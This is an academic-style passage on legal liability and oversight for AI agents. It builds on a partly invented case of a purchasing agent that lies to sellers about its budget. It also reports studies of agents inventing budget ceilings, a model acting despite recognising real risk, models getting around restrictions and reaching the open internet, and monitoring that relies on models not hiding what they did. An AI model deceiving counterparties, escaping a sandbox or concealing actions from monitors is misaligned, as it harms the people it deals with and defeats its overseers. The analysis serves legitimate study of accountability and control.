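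Reasonable care will not prevent every loss. If an employee's checks catch 95% of the false ceilings, 3.5% of all negotiations will still contain one, and those sellers will have no negligence claim against the firm. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if careful use cannot eliminate the risk from AI agents. Gervais and Nay suggest mandatory insurance, compensation funds or making businesses pay for the harm their systems cause, regardless of fault. The argument for these measures does not depend on AI agents making choices, since it would be just as strong for a dangerous chemical.

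### Product liability

The seller might also sue the company that developed the purchasing agent. Under product liability law, a manufacturer can be liable for a defective design if a reasonable alternative design would have avoided a foreseeable risk. American courts long treated software as information or a service rather than a product, which blocked most such claims.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* is the best-known sign of change. A fourteen-year-old boy became intensely attached to a chatbot on the Character.AI platform and took his own life. His mother alleged that the company had designed the chatbot to encourage emotional dependence without adequate safeguards. The defendants called the chatbot a neutral tool whose output was protected speech. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed the case to proceed, including claims about the product's design. Gervais and Nay read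 the ruling to mean that the company's ability to foresee users' dependence mattered and that the chatbot's lack of consciousness did not decide the case.

The court ruled only on whether the claims could go ahead, and the defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. The case shows that a court can examine a harmful conversation as a design problem without deciding what the chatbot wanted, but it does not establish that every harmful answer is a defect.

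The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in October 2024, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Claimants do not have to prove fault. When judging whether a product is defective, a court must consider any ability the product has to keep learning after its release. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

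The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a defendant's breach of duty caused the AI system's harmful output, unless the defendant showed otherwise. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal (Gervais and Nay date this a year too early). Each country's own law therefore still largely governs fault-based claims.

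None of this helps the seller much. The EU directive compensates individuals, not companies, for death, injury, damaged property and lost data. American product liability likewise usually excludes purely financial losses. A claim against the developer would be much more likely to succeed if the purchasing agent had caused physical damage, such as a fire.

### California's ban on the autonomy defence

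In tort law, someone else's free and deliberate act can relieve of liability the person who set events in motion. A landlord who leaves a ladder in the yard may not be liable if a burglar uses it to break into a flat, because the burglar chose to do so. By the same reasoning, stronger evidence that an AI agent chose its action gives whoever deployed it a stronger excuse.

Since January 2026, California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* (AB 316) has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending against a claim by asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule makes no exception for systems with free will, so Air Canada's argument would fail in California even if its chatbot met List's three conditions.

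AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis of the bill, notes that claimants must still prove every element of their case. It also found no example of a defendant who had won by arguing that the AI acted autonomously, so the law was a precaution. Business groups feared the law would exclude evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. As enacted, it explicitly allows evidence on all three.

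In a claim under Californian law, the firm therefore could not argue that the purchasing agent misled the seller on its own initiative. It could argue that the seller would have accepted $90,000 anyway, that nobody could have foreseen a lie, or that the developer was partly to blame. The foreseeability argument is close to the one the statute bars, because "it acted on its own" and "we could not have known it would do that" may rest on the same evidence. Courts do not yet seem to have had to separate the two. The difference matters most for new kinds of behaviour, because the foreseeability argument becomes much weaker once developers and users know that negotiating agents invent budgets.

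### Claims that depend on intent

Some civil wrongs require a state of mind. For fraud, the seller would normally have to show that whoever made the statement knew it was false or didn't care whether it was true. No employee knew about the message, so the firm could argue that nobody had the required knowledge. This reverses Air Canada's defence, since it relies on the system not being independent enough. According to Mealey's *OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI made such an argument in May 2026, when it told a federal judge in Illinois that ChatGPT is a tool that predicts likely outputs and cannot have the knowledge needed to interfere wrongfully with a contract. AB 316 does not bar that defence.

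Ayres and Balkin think that current AI programs have no intentions like those of humans, but that courts should presume a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a human defendant would be liable only for acting purposely, knowingly or recklessly, Ayres and Balkin would judge the people who design, maintain and use AI by whether they acted reasonably. The law requires proof of a guilty state of mind partly to protect people's freedom, a freedom that AI programs don't have. Without that requirement, people might keep quiet for fear of heavy liability for an innocent mistake.

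This would solve the seller's problem, since it is foreseeable that a seller will believe a stated budget. But it would also count every foreseeable side effect as intended, including the seller's lost income. That is harmless when the only issue is compensation, but harder to accept when a finding of intent leads to punitive damages, because the people who pay them may also have made an innocent mistake.

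Gervais and Nay want courts to look at the system's behaviour instead of making a blanket presumption. They separate three layers of legal questions. The status layer concerns whether an AI system is a legal person, which they reject. The attribution layer concerns when to treat its conduct as intentional and to whom that conduct belongs. The governance layer concerns how to manage risk and compensate victims, for example through insurance. An obvious worry is that treating a system's conduct as intentional turns it into a person under another name. They answer that courts can do so for one kind of claim only, and that a human or company remains responsible. They propose five factors:

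| Factor | What favours treating conduct as intentional | The purchasing agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy and initiative | The system chooses strategies that nobody gave it | Strong, since nobody suggested the false limit |
| Goal persistence | It adapts to obstacles and keeps the same objective | Unclear until someone tests it on sellers who refuse |
| Inducement of reliance | Its design leads people to trust it | Moderate, since it wrote as the firm's buyer |
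| Opacity | Nobody can reconstruct why it acted | Moderate, since its messages survive but its reasons are uncertain |
| Deployment context | The field is high-risk or the people are vulnerable | Weak, since two businesses were haggling |

Only the first two factors describe how the system pursues a goal. Opacity is a reason to spare the claimant from proving something that only the defendant could investigate, but it is not evidence of intent, since a broken machine can also be opaque. Gervais and Nay accept that their factors do not reveal what a system intends, and that a system may meet the standard for tort but not for crime. Still, it is misleading to call a system's conduct "intentional" when that conclusion depends partly on whether the user was a child.

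### Fifty servers and a hundred negotiations

Gervais and Nay report two experiments meant to show that AI agents behave in ways that courts associate with intent. In the first, an agent had to build a working web server with a login system while the software around it kept failing. Files were missing, permissions were wrong, another program occupied the connection it needed, or its settings became corrupted partway through. Across 50 trials with varying failures, the agent rarely just repeated a failed command and never switched to a different goal. It finished more often when all four kinds of failure occurred together than when the failures were mild, apparently because the combined failures led it to abandon its approach and try a completely different one.

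Zero changes of goal in 50 trials is not conclusive, because an agent that changes its goal in about 5.8% of trials would still have a 5% chance of showing none (0.942^50 ≈ 0.05). A bigger problem is that the agent had little reason to change its goal. The failures made the task harder but gave the agent nothing else to pursue, whereas GPT-OSS-20B went out of its way to get a useless key.

In the second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence 100 times. One had instructions to minimise cost, maximise flexibility and obtain the source code, and the other to maximise revenue, protect its intellectual property and ensure compliance. Neither received a contract template or a list of tactics. Every negotiation ended in agreement, typically within half the permitted rounds. The agents consistently used misleading tactics, including "manufactured budget ceilings" and cost constraints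 that were not in their instructions.

That closely resembles what the purchasing agent did, except that the purchasing agent misstated a budget it knew, while Gervais and Nay's agents made one up when they had none. Gervais and Nay do not report how many negotiations contained an invented ceiling. The instructions did not include tactics, but that does not show that the agents devised them, because haggling is common in training text.

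Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, designed the experimental set-up, ran the trials and made the first evaluation of the results, "with minimal human steering". Gervais and Nay present this as further evidence of how much such systems can do without people. It is also a reason for caution, because an AI that misunderstood what counts as a change of goal could have made the same mistake in both the design and the grading. People could check for this by grading a sample of the transcripts without knowing Claude Code's conclusions. Knowing which model the experiments tested would also help, but Gervais and Nay do not name it.

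They also do not describe a comparison with a scripted program. A simple script that worked through a list of alternative installation methods would also avoid repeating itself and never change its goal. Another script could open every negotiation with an invented ceiling. If the scripts scored as well as the agents, the measures would not distinguish intent from ordinary automation.

The experiments are therefore weak evidence of intent. They are more useful for showing negligence, because a firm can foresee false budget claims whether they come from a plan or from habit. Such tactics kept appearing across 100 negotiations, so a firm that knows of the results cannot easily argue that the purchasing agent's message was unforeseeable.

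### Finding where the agent left its task

Yao proposes a different way to divide responsibility, based on how the agent's actions relate to the user's plan. The framework draws on Michael Bratman's philosophy of action, in which people coordinate by fitting their smaller plans into a shared larger one. It distinguishes pure tool use, where the user controls each step; collaborative planning, where one side sets the objective or proposes a plan and the other carries it out; and autonomous drift, where the agent pursues something the user never endorsed.

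A court would use the log of the interaction to classify the harmful step. Applied to the false message, Yao's four questions give these answers:

1. Did a person set an overall objective? Yes, the firm asked for a low price.
2. Does a chain of subgoals or actions connect that objective to the harmful step? Apparently, since the false limit was a way to lower the price.
3. Was the step within the agent's permissions? It was allowed to write to sellers, but nobody had addressed lying.
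4. Did it take a high-risk step without confirmation, such as one that affects a third party or has legal consequences? Yes.

The message therefore falls under collaborative planning, where Yao compares the AI agent to an independent contractor. A client who specifies only the result is generally not liable for a contractor's wrongful methods, so Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer who let the agent act without suitable limits. Gervais and Nay also start from the fact that the user left the method to the agent, but they hold the user responsible.

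Their view seems better for the purchasing agent because software, unlike a human contractor, cannot be made to pay damages. Yao's rule could also reward a firm for not supervising its agent, although Yao would reduce this problem by assigning some fault to users who knowingly grant blanket authority. The disagreement may make little difference here, because a firm that set the agent's instructions and spending limit is arguably its deployer, but it matters more to someone who uses a ready-made service.

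Yao gives the example of one such user, Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao argues that a general request like his should not authorise a five-figure commitment, and that the developer may be at fault if the system had no spending cap or confirmation step. This argument is persuasive about how to divide liability between Heyneman and the developer. Whether the organisers could have enforced the sponsorship is a separate question of contract law, and would depend on what Heyneman had led them to believe about the agent's authority.

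Yao would require developers to build in such confirmation steps, clear signs of uncertainty, regular checks against the user's goals, and logs that nobody can secretly alter. A court can check for these features without understanding the model. The purchasing agent's confirmation step could apply to any statement about the firm's finances.

Autonomous drift has the opposite effect on the user's liability. Yao compares it to a "frolic", the legal term for an employee's departure from their work for their own purposes, for which the employer is not liable. The user would no longer be liable, and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design. If the purchasing agent had published an attack on the seller after losing a negotiation, liability would depend largely on whether it was still trying to get a lower price or had adopted a new aim.

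That is a question about the agent's goals. Yao calls attempts to look inside neural networks a "dead end" for courts and relies on the log instead. This may be too optimistic, because a log can record every message and still omit the reason for one, especially as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Repeated negotiations, such as those in which the seller guaranteed the discount, can help reveal that reason without requiring courts to look inside the model.

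## Judging whether the system itself can be blamed or punished

A court can make the firm compensate the seller without deciding what the purchasing agent intended. But a criminal conviction condemns the offender as well as imposing a penalty, so most serious crimes require a guilty mind (*mens rea*). Whether an AI system chose its act therefore matters more in criminal law than in any other area of law.

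### Four grades of guilt

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal law that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four guilty states of mind. People act with *purpose* if they consciously aim at the result, and with *knowledge* if they are practically certain it will follow. They are *reckless* if they consciously disregard a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and *negligent* if they should have noticed such a risk but did not. Recklessness and negligence also require behaviour far below the standard of a law-abiding or reasonable person.

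Abbott and Sarch (2019), in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence*, sketch how a court could apply the concepts of purpose, knowledge and recklessness to software. An AI system would have an outcome as its purpose if it looked for ways to make that outcome more likely and adjusted its behaviour accordingly. They imagine a driverless car that hits pedestrians to reduce the shadows on the street, because fewer shadows help it drive reliably. They suspect that the car would count as hitting the pedestrians purposely, since it does so as a means to another end. Knowledge would be a set of tendencies, such as answering yes when asked whether a fact is practically certain, acting as if it were true, and changing plans on learning that it is not. Recklessness would require only awareness of a substantial risk.

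Several earlier tests bear on these grades, although the results for the purchasing agent are invented:

| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The purchasing agent's false ceilings fell from 70 runs in 100 to 8 when the seller guaranteed the discount | It aimed at the discount; the runs with the broker would show whether it also aimed at the seller's false belief |
| Knowledge | Its false limit rose and fell with the real one | It used the real limit when it wrote the false one |
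| Recklessness | Given stronger evidence, Claude Mythos 5 wrote in 88% of runs that its target might be real, and it went ahead in about 45% | It sometimes acted despite a risk it had put into words |
| Negligence | A reminder to reflect cut GPT-4.1's blind intentions from 84.4% to 44.4% | It could have noticed many of the problems it missed |

The two percentages for Mythos 5 add up to 133%, so the model must have done both in at least 33% of the runs. That looks a lot like recklessness, although Anthropic's assessment warns against inferring a model's beliefs from what it writes. Negligence is easier to show, but the standard is harder to apply because nobody has settled how careful a reasonable AI system would be.

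A criminal court also needs proof beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil court decides on what is more likely than not. Of the original 70 false ceilings, 8 remained after the guarantee, so about 11% may have come from something other than the pursuit of a discount. A civil court could ignore this, but an 11% chance that the message was a habit may well be a reasonable doubt in a criminal court.

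Even a system that clearly fits one of the grades may be the wrong kind of thing to convict. Abbott and Sarch distinguish two versions of this objection. The narrow version is that a machine has no mental states, so it cannot commit a crime that requires one. The broad version is that a machine cannot weigh reasons, so it cannot have the kind of culpability that criminal law condemns.

Their answer to the broad version starts from the prevailing theory that criminal culpability means showing too little regard for interests the law protects. A company does this if it learns that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and carries on as before. An AI system would do the same if it could take people's interests into account but acted as if they hardly mattered. The purchasing agent might show such disregard by lying just as often to sellers that have more to lose.

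Keshet would reply that a system incapable of regard cannot show too little of it. Abbott and Sarch can partly avoid this objection because they are defining legal culpability, which they say requires less than moral responsibility. But a conviction gets much of its force from the public's belief that the offender deserved it, and a definition loose enough to include software might weaken that belief when the offender is a person.

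### Hallevy's case for direct liability

Gabriel Hallevy, a law professor, is the best-known defender of convicting AI systems. His *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010) proposes three models. In the first, "perpetration via another", a person uses the AI system to commit a crime. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that this model does not credit the system with human attributes, so the person is the offender, as an adult who sends a small child to steal is the thief. In the second, people are liable for a crime that was a natural and probable consequence of how they built or used the system. In the third, direct liability, the system itself is guilty.

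The second model fits a case that Abbott and Sarch describe. In an art project, a program called Random Darknet Shopper received $100 in bitcoin each week to spend on an online black market. It bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport, among other things, and in 2015 Swiss police seized the program and its purchases. They later returned everything except the Ecstasy. Nobody had told the program to buy drugs, but it was foreseeable that a program shopping on a black market would buy some.

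Hallevy bases the third model on the definition of a crime, which requires an external element, such as an act that causes harm, and an internal one, such as intent. Hallevy argues that anyone or anything that satisfies both is guilty, as companies already can be, and that a sufficiently advanced AI system could satisfy both. In the preface to *Liability for Crimes Involving Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Hallevy (2015) accepts that perhaps nobody should impose criminal liability on machines, but calls such liability an "odd consequence" that is inevitable unless the basic definitions of criminal law change.

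Criminal liability does not seem inevitable for an AI system that meets the elements of an offence, because existing law already has ways to exclude machines. A six-year-old can satisfy both elements of theft by deliberately taking a toy that she knows belongs to someone else, but courts do not convict her because the law treats her as too young to be responsible. Hallevy therefore needs to show that an AI system has the capacity that young children lack, which is much the same as the moral cognition that List requires for blame. The Model Penal Code also requires a voluntary act, and Abbott and Sarch cite a reading on which only movements guided by conscious mental representations count.

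### Companies as the test case

Hallevy's strongest support is the comparison with companies, which commit crimes despite having no brains or bodies. A company's guilt can also differ from that of its staff. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing 193 people. The official inquiry found the company "infected with the disease of sloppiness" from top to bottom, but List (2021) observes in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* that nobody bore as much legal responsibility as seemed appropriate.

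A group can reach a decision that none of its members supports. *Do group agents have free will?* (List, 2023) illustrates this with an example that List developed with the philosopher Philip Pettit. A board will install a safety device only if the danger is serious, the device works and the firm can afford it. Each of the three directors rejects a different one of these claims and accepts the other two, so all three oppose the device. But each claim has two votes out of three, so a board that votes claim by claim commits the firm to installing something that no director wants. If such a decision caused harm, it would be hard to blame any director for it.

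List and Pettit propose three conditions for a group to be fit to bear responsibility. The group must be able to make judgements about right and wrong and respond to them appropriately. It must have the information it needs for those judgements, or reasonable access to it. It must also have control over its choice. A company with a working ethics committee can meet all three, and outsiders can challenge its conduct and expect reasons in reply.

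The purchasing agent does well on two of these conditions, since it used its real limit and the earlier trials are good evidence of control. The first condition is more difficult. The agent lied less when it learned that lying is wrong, but this does not show that it judged anything to be wrong. In 2021, List thought that AI systems did not yet meet this condition, but that electronic hardware was no barrier in principle.

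A company may be able to respond to moral reasons only because the people in it can. List considers this objection and replies that what matters is whether the company as a whole responds, however it does so. That is a reasonable answer for blame, but the people matter more for punishment. A fine costs the shareholders money, and the directors can then fire managers and rewrite procedures. An AI system has no shareholders or directors of its own, so somebody else would have to pay the fine.

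A company also persists over time. List mentions Exxon, which made accurate climate forecasts in the 1970s and 1980s and then spent decades publicly disparaging such science. Most of the staff have changed, but it is the same company, with records and assets that connect it to what it did. By contrast, the copy of the purchasing agent that wrote to the seller may no longer exist, and other firms may have given the underlying model honest instructions, so neither the copy nor the model is an obvious defendant.

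### Electronic persons

A legal person can own property, sign contracts and be a party to a lawsuit. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for compensating people for any damage they cause. The resolution dealt with compensation rather than guilt, and it did not change the law. EU lawmakers have generally resisted the idea since. In the United States, Idaho and Utah have passed statutes against AI personhood.

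List defends a limited version of legal personhood for AI systems. Legal personhood is a package of powers and duties, and giving an entity some of them does not imply that it matters morally. A university can own buildings and hire staff because it could not do its work otherwise, and an AI system that makes contracts might need similar powers to do its work. The system could then be insured, and people could claim against it directly.

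Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case against treating AI systems as legal persons. One of their worries, as Ungless, Horne and Ross (2025) note in *Till I can get my satisfaction*, is that companies would shift responsibility onto an AI system that nobody can usefully punish. For example, a firm could set up its AI purchasing agent as a separate legal person with $500 in its account. A seller who won a $14,000 claim against the agent would then collect only $500.

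Something like this happened with the International Tin Council, an international organisation that a group of states used to try to control the world tin market. The council went bankrupt when the price of tin collapsed. The English courts held that it was a legal person in its own right, so its creditors could not recover the debts from the states behind it. Courts can look behind a legal person to the people who control it, but they do so rarely and unpredictably.

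List replies that making AI systems legal persons need not absolve the people who run them, just as making companies legal persons has not absolved their directors. He would also require assets, guarantees or insurance before AI systems could be used in high-stakes settings. This would solve the problem of an AI system having no money to pay a claim, but electronic personhood would then add little. If the firm has to buy the insurance anyway, the seller might as well claim against the firm, as sellers already can.

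### What punishment would achieve

Legal theorists usually justify punishment as a way to give offenders what they deserve, deter crime, reform offenders, keep dangerous people away from others, or express condemnation. Most of these aims fit AI systems poorly. Abbott and Sarch assume that AI systems feel nothing and have no interests, in which case punishment cannot make them suffer, as retribution requires. If that assumption is wrong, punishing a system could hurt it, and the prosecution would need even stronger evidence that the system deserved it.

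Abbott and Sarch think the AI of their time was unlikely to respond to the threat of punishment. The purchasing agent did lie less when a lie could cost the firm its saving, but making the firm pay a penalty would have the same effect without putting software on trial. Threatening the system itself could backfire, because a system that expected to be deleted for lying would face a dilemma like those in Kutasov and colleagues' tests and have an added reason to hide its lies.

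Convicting the system might still deter people. If courts could order the destruction of an AI system that had committed a serious crime, its owners would lose a valuable asset, and developers would take more care. This is probably the best practical argument for punishing AI, but it assumes that the system is expensive to replace. Deleting one copy of the purchasing agent would cost the firm almost nothing, because it could start another in seconds, while deleting the underlying model would punish every other business that uses it.

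Hallevy suggests equivalents for human sentences, such as deletion in place of the death penalty and work for the public good in place of community service. Retraining could count as reform, and withdrawing the system's permission to write to sellers would stop it from reaching new victims. These are sensible responses to a system that lies, but the firm can carry them out right away, without a trial or proof of intent.

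That leaves condemnation. The legal scholar Christina Mulligan argues that people harmed by a robot may need revenge on the robot itself, because punishing someone else might not satisfy them. Abbott and Sarch accept that punishing AI could vindicate victims, but they liken punishing it just to please angry people to giving in to a mob. They add that it could suggest AI systems are on a par with people and deserve rights. They conclude that nothing rules out punishing AI in principle, but that the drawbacks are too great when milder reforms would achieve much the same.

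### The retribution gap

The philosopher John Danaher argued in 2016 that robots would create a "retribution gap", in which people want someone punished for a harm but nobody deserves the punishment. When something bad happens, people look for someone who deserves to suffer for it. As robots do more, they will cause more of the harm, and people will want to punish them or their makers. But robots lack the moral capacities needed to deserve punishment, and their makers will often have done nothing to deserve it.

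Unlike Matthias's responsibility gap, this gap remains after the victim is compensated. A seller who has recovered all its losses may still be angry about the lie. Danaher mainly feared that people would pick a scapegoat, such as the employee who typed the instruction. The argument assumes that people will still want punishment once they understand what an AI system is, which is a question for psychologists.

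So far, people's wish to punish AI systems seems fairly robust. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021) ran two studies with 3,559 participants to compare attitudes to electronic personhood with attitudes to existing liability rules. According to Ungless and colleagues' review, participants considered AI systems moderately responsible for harm in fields such as medicine and war, and wanted to punish the systems. They expected punishment to reform the systems, but not to deter them or work as retribution. Most were also unwilling to grant AI systems assets or independence, which Lima and colleagues regard as preconditions for legal punishment. A chapter on criminal law, *Forms of Robot Liability*, similarly reports that a fairly large share of the public supports punishing robots, although many know that doing so would not serve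 the normal purposes of punishment.

People sometimes punish a machine even at a loss to themselves. In an experiment by Ferdig and Mishra that the review describes, a computer program deceived participants by splitting a shared fund unfairly. Participants gave up some of their own reward to reduce the computer's, and later acknowledged that money means nothing to a computer. Their impulse apparently differed from their considered opinion, so a survey of considered opinions alone may underestimate the gap.

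Punishing the machine may also satisfy people less than they expect. In a pilot study for *Artificial Intelligence and Machines Are Capable of Harm*, Eng and Yam found that people regard machines as capable of wrongdoing and punish them accordingly. In further experiments, people felt that less justice had been done when the offender was a machine rather than a human. This weakens Mulligan's argument, because revenge on a robot does not close the retribution gap if it leaves the robot's victims unsatisfied.

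### Free will, knowledge and shared blame

It is less clear whether the public thinks AI systems act freely. In one study by Nahmias and colleagues, participants were "not very confident" either way about whether robots have free will. People seem more willing to attribute knowledge to machines. When Stuart and Kneer asked whether a robot had really known that harm would occur or had only "known" it in a figurative sense, participants chose real knowledge, so they were not just using Dennett's intentional stance for convenience.

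In psychology experiments that describe the same harmful act to different people, with either a human or an AI system as the culprit, participants usually blame the human more. These experiments don't show that blaming an AI system leaves less blame for the people behind it, because they compare two culprits in separate stories, whereas the purchasing agent and the firm appear in the same story. Two burglars can also each deserve full blame for the same burglary, so blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. Ungless and colleagues mention a shift of blame from humans to AI mainly as a concern that researchers have raised. They call for studies of when companies succeed in using algorithms to distance themselves from their actions, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

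A direct test would keep the firm's conduct the same and change only the description of the software. One group would read that the purchasing agent "decided to mislead the seller", the other that it "produced an incorrect figure", and everyone would rate the firm's blame from 0 to 100. If ratings typically vary by about 25 points between people, then with 100 people in each group, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about 7 points, small enough to detect a 10-point fall. The test should also measure blame and punishment separately. A well-known study of driverless cars measured blame partly by asking whether the engineer deserved punishment and whether the car should be "destroyed", and the answers to those two questions may not be comparable.

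If such a fall did appear, firms would have a reason to describe their software as making choices. Courts should then be wary of that description even when it is accurate, because a firm can still be at fault for deploying software that chooses freely. In the same way, a person who hires a liar and sends him out unsupervised has done something wrong, even if the liar lies freely.

### Recklessness in deployment

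For that wrong, a prosecutor can look for a different basis for guilt, namely recklessness by the person who put the system to work. According to List, people can be responsible for what an AI system does because they operated it, authorised its use or designed it. In the firm's case, these people might be the employee who typed the instruction, the manager who approved the system and the developer's engineers.

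Suppose the manager had seen test results in which the agent invented a budget ceiling in 70 of 100 negotiations, and used the agent anyway. The risk of deceiving a seller was substantial and is hard to justify, since one more sentence in the instruction might have removed most of it. The manager knew about the risk and disregarded it. None of this depends on whether the agent has beliefs, and the evidence would be emails and test reports.

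The manager may even have had something close to knowledge. If each negotiation has a 70% chance of containing a false ceiling, the chance of at least one in four negotiations is

1 − 0.3^4 ≈ 0.99.

So the manager was practically certain that some seller would receive a false statement, without knowing which one. Criminal law does not readily treat this as knowledge. A company that builds enough skyscrapers can be nearly certain that a worker will die, yet we do not say that its directors knowingly kill. But builders take precautions against a risk that comes with useful work, and this manager took none. Recklessness describes the manager's fault better, because it depends on whether the risk was justified.

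Recklessness is a crime only if an offence covers it. Abbott and Sarch propose new offences for designing, testing or operating AI systems negligently. They also propose a "Responsible Person" for a system, who would commit a crime by recklessly or negligently failing in duties set by statute. They are much more reluctant to convict that person without any fault, because someone who took every reasonable care has done nothing to condemn. For harm that no careful person could have prevented, they prefer civil liability or a compensation fund like the American fund for vaccine injuries, which is financed by a tax on vaccines.

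The Responsible Person could easily become the kind of scapegoat Danaher describes, a junior employee blamed because their name is on a form. Requiring recklessness, or at least serious negligence, gives some protection against this. The law should also give the role to someone who can change or stop the system, because someone who can do neither can hardly be said to disregard a risk.

### Whether anyone committed fraud

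A human buyer who told the same lie might not be guilty of fraud either. Under the Model Penal Code, theft by deception means obtaining property by purposely creating a false impression, but exaggeration unlikely to deceive ordinary people in the seller's position does not count. In *United States v. Weimert* (2016), a federal appeals court overturned the fraud convictions of a banker who had misled the parties to a property deal about each other's negotiating positions. A buyer who lies about the most they will pay deceives the seller in a similar way. The seller's best reply is again that "cannot exceed" states a fact.

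If the statement does count, the purchasing agent comes closest to having the required state of mind. It still cannot be guilty under present law, because it is not a legal person. Changing the law would not be enough to justify a conviction, because nobody has shown that the agent understands why misleading someone is wrong. Convicting it without that understanding would treat it more harshly than the law treats a six-year-old.

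Neither the employee who typed the instruction nor the engineers who trained the model knew of the lie. The firm can be guilty, but American courts usually convict a company by attributing to it the guilty mind of someone who works for it, and in this case there is no such person. Treating the system's conduct as intentional, as Gervais and Nay propose, would not supply the missing guilty mind, since they accept that their standard may fall short of what criminal law requires.

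On these facts, nobody committed fraud, though the seller may still have a civil claim. A manager who had read the test results and carried on would have been reckless, but theft by deception requires purpose, so a prosecutor would need an offence like those Abbott and Sarch propose. If the manager had picked this agent *because* it lies about budgets, Hallevy's first model would apply, and the manager would be guilty of any fraud as if they had written the message themselves.

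## Setting oversight according to what the tests show

A manager who has seen the purchasing agent bluff in 70 of 100 test negotiations can act before it writes to a real seller. At that point the firm needs to predict what the agent will do with its access, and doesn't need to know whether it deserves blame. An agent that regularly sends false figures needs just as much oversight even if Keshet is right that language models never decide anything.

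### Four findings and four measures

Some of the earlier tests do help with that forecast, and each of these findings calls for a different response:

| Finding | Measure | Reason | Cost if the test is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong goal pursuit | Narrower permissions | The system will probably use whatever routes to the goal its tools leave open | The firm loses work that the system would have done safely |
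| Weak response to reasons to stop | Human approval before steps that nobody can undo | A person can refuse where the system would carry on | Staff spend time on harmless requests and may start approving them unread |
| Harmful intended means | Delayed release, with retraining and new tests | A system that loses one harmful means may look for another | Users wait for a system that was safe all along |
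| Poor grasp of the real situation | Monitoring that does not rely on the system's own account | The system cannot report a danger it has misread | False alarms interrupt work, and staff read private messages for nothing |

The firm wanted an agent that works hard to get a low price and stops when it should, so strong goal pursuit is not a fault in itself. Narrower permissions make most sense when an agent pursues its goal strongly and also responds weakly to reasons to stop.

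For the purchasing agent, the third row matters most, because the earlier trials suggest that it states false price ceilings to get discounts. It seems to understand the situation well. The firm should therefore keep it away from real sellers, add a sentence about honesty to its instruction and run the tests again.

The costs in the table are those of a false alarm. A test can also miss a real danger, so the firm has to decide how many clean runs are enough. Suppose, as in the negligence example, that having an employee read the messages costs $100 per deal and catches 95% of false ceilings, each of which costs a seller $14,000. If p is the share of deals with a false ceiling, reading the messages prevents more harm than it costs when

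0.95 × p × 14,000 > 100,

which means when p is above about 0.75%. An agent that lies at exactly this rate would get through 100 test runs without a single lie 47% of the time (0.9925^100 ≈ 0.47). The firm would need about 400 clean runs to bring that chance down to 5%. Even then, the result would apply only to sellers like those in the tests.

Low measured rates can still justify monitoring. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's published tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model got around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of its responses. Anthropic nevertheless urged early users not to run it unmonitored. That seems right, because a rate just under 0.01% would mean almost 100 cases per million responses.

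The fourth row calls for monitoring from outside the model, as Anthropic's cybersecurity tests showed. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, all four incidents in which models reached the open internet happened in tests built by the same outside partner. An alarm on outgoing connections could have caught them at once, whatever the models believed about where they were. Anthropic reports that searching the transcripts worked partly because the models never tried to conceal what they had done. It would work less well on a system that concealed its actions to reach its goal.

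### Meaningful human control

Human approval can fail too, if the person approving has no real control. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argues that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone whose job is to push a button whenever a light goes on has too little information and too few options to control what happens. The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where few of the many people demanding such control could define it.

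Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their definition on Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. But they treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act, so the people and the machine together have to respond to reasons. The machine doesn't have to be a moral agent. They set two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing.

The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person knows something only if they would not have believed it had it been false. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a program that perfectly separates photographs of wolves and huskies by looking for snow in the background. The program doesn't track the animals, because it would call a husky in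 the snow a wolf.

The purchasing agent might save the firm money in the same lucky way. An investigator can test this by changing the firm's reasons. Suppose the firm tells the agent that it hopes to buy from this seller for ten years and would rather pay more than mislead it. If the false ceiling still appears in about 70 of 100 runs, the agent is not tracking what the firm cares about.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may fairly hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine a case that fails this requirement, in which programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the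 weapon.

A firm could easily end up in the same position. The developer's engineers may know that their model bluffs but assume that customers check its messages. The employee who typed the instruction may accept that the firm is responsible for those messages but not know that the agent bluffs. The firm would avoid this problem if a manager read the test results and signed for the agent's use.

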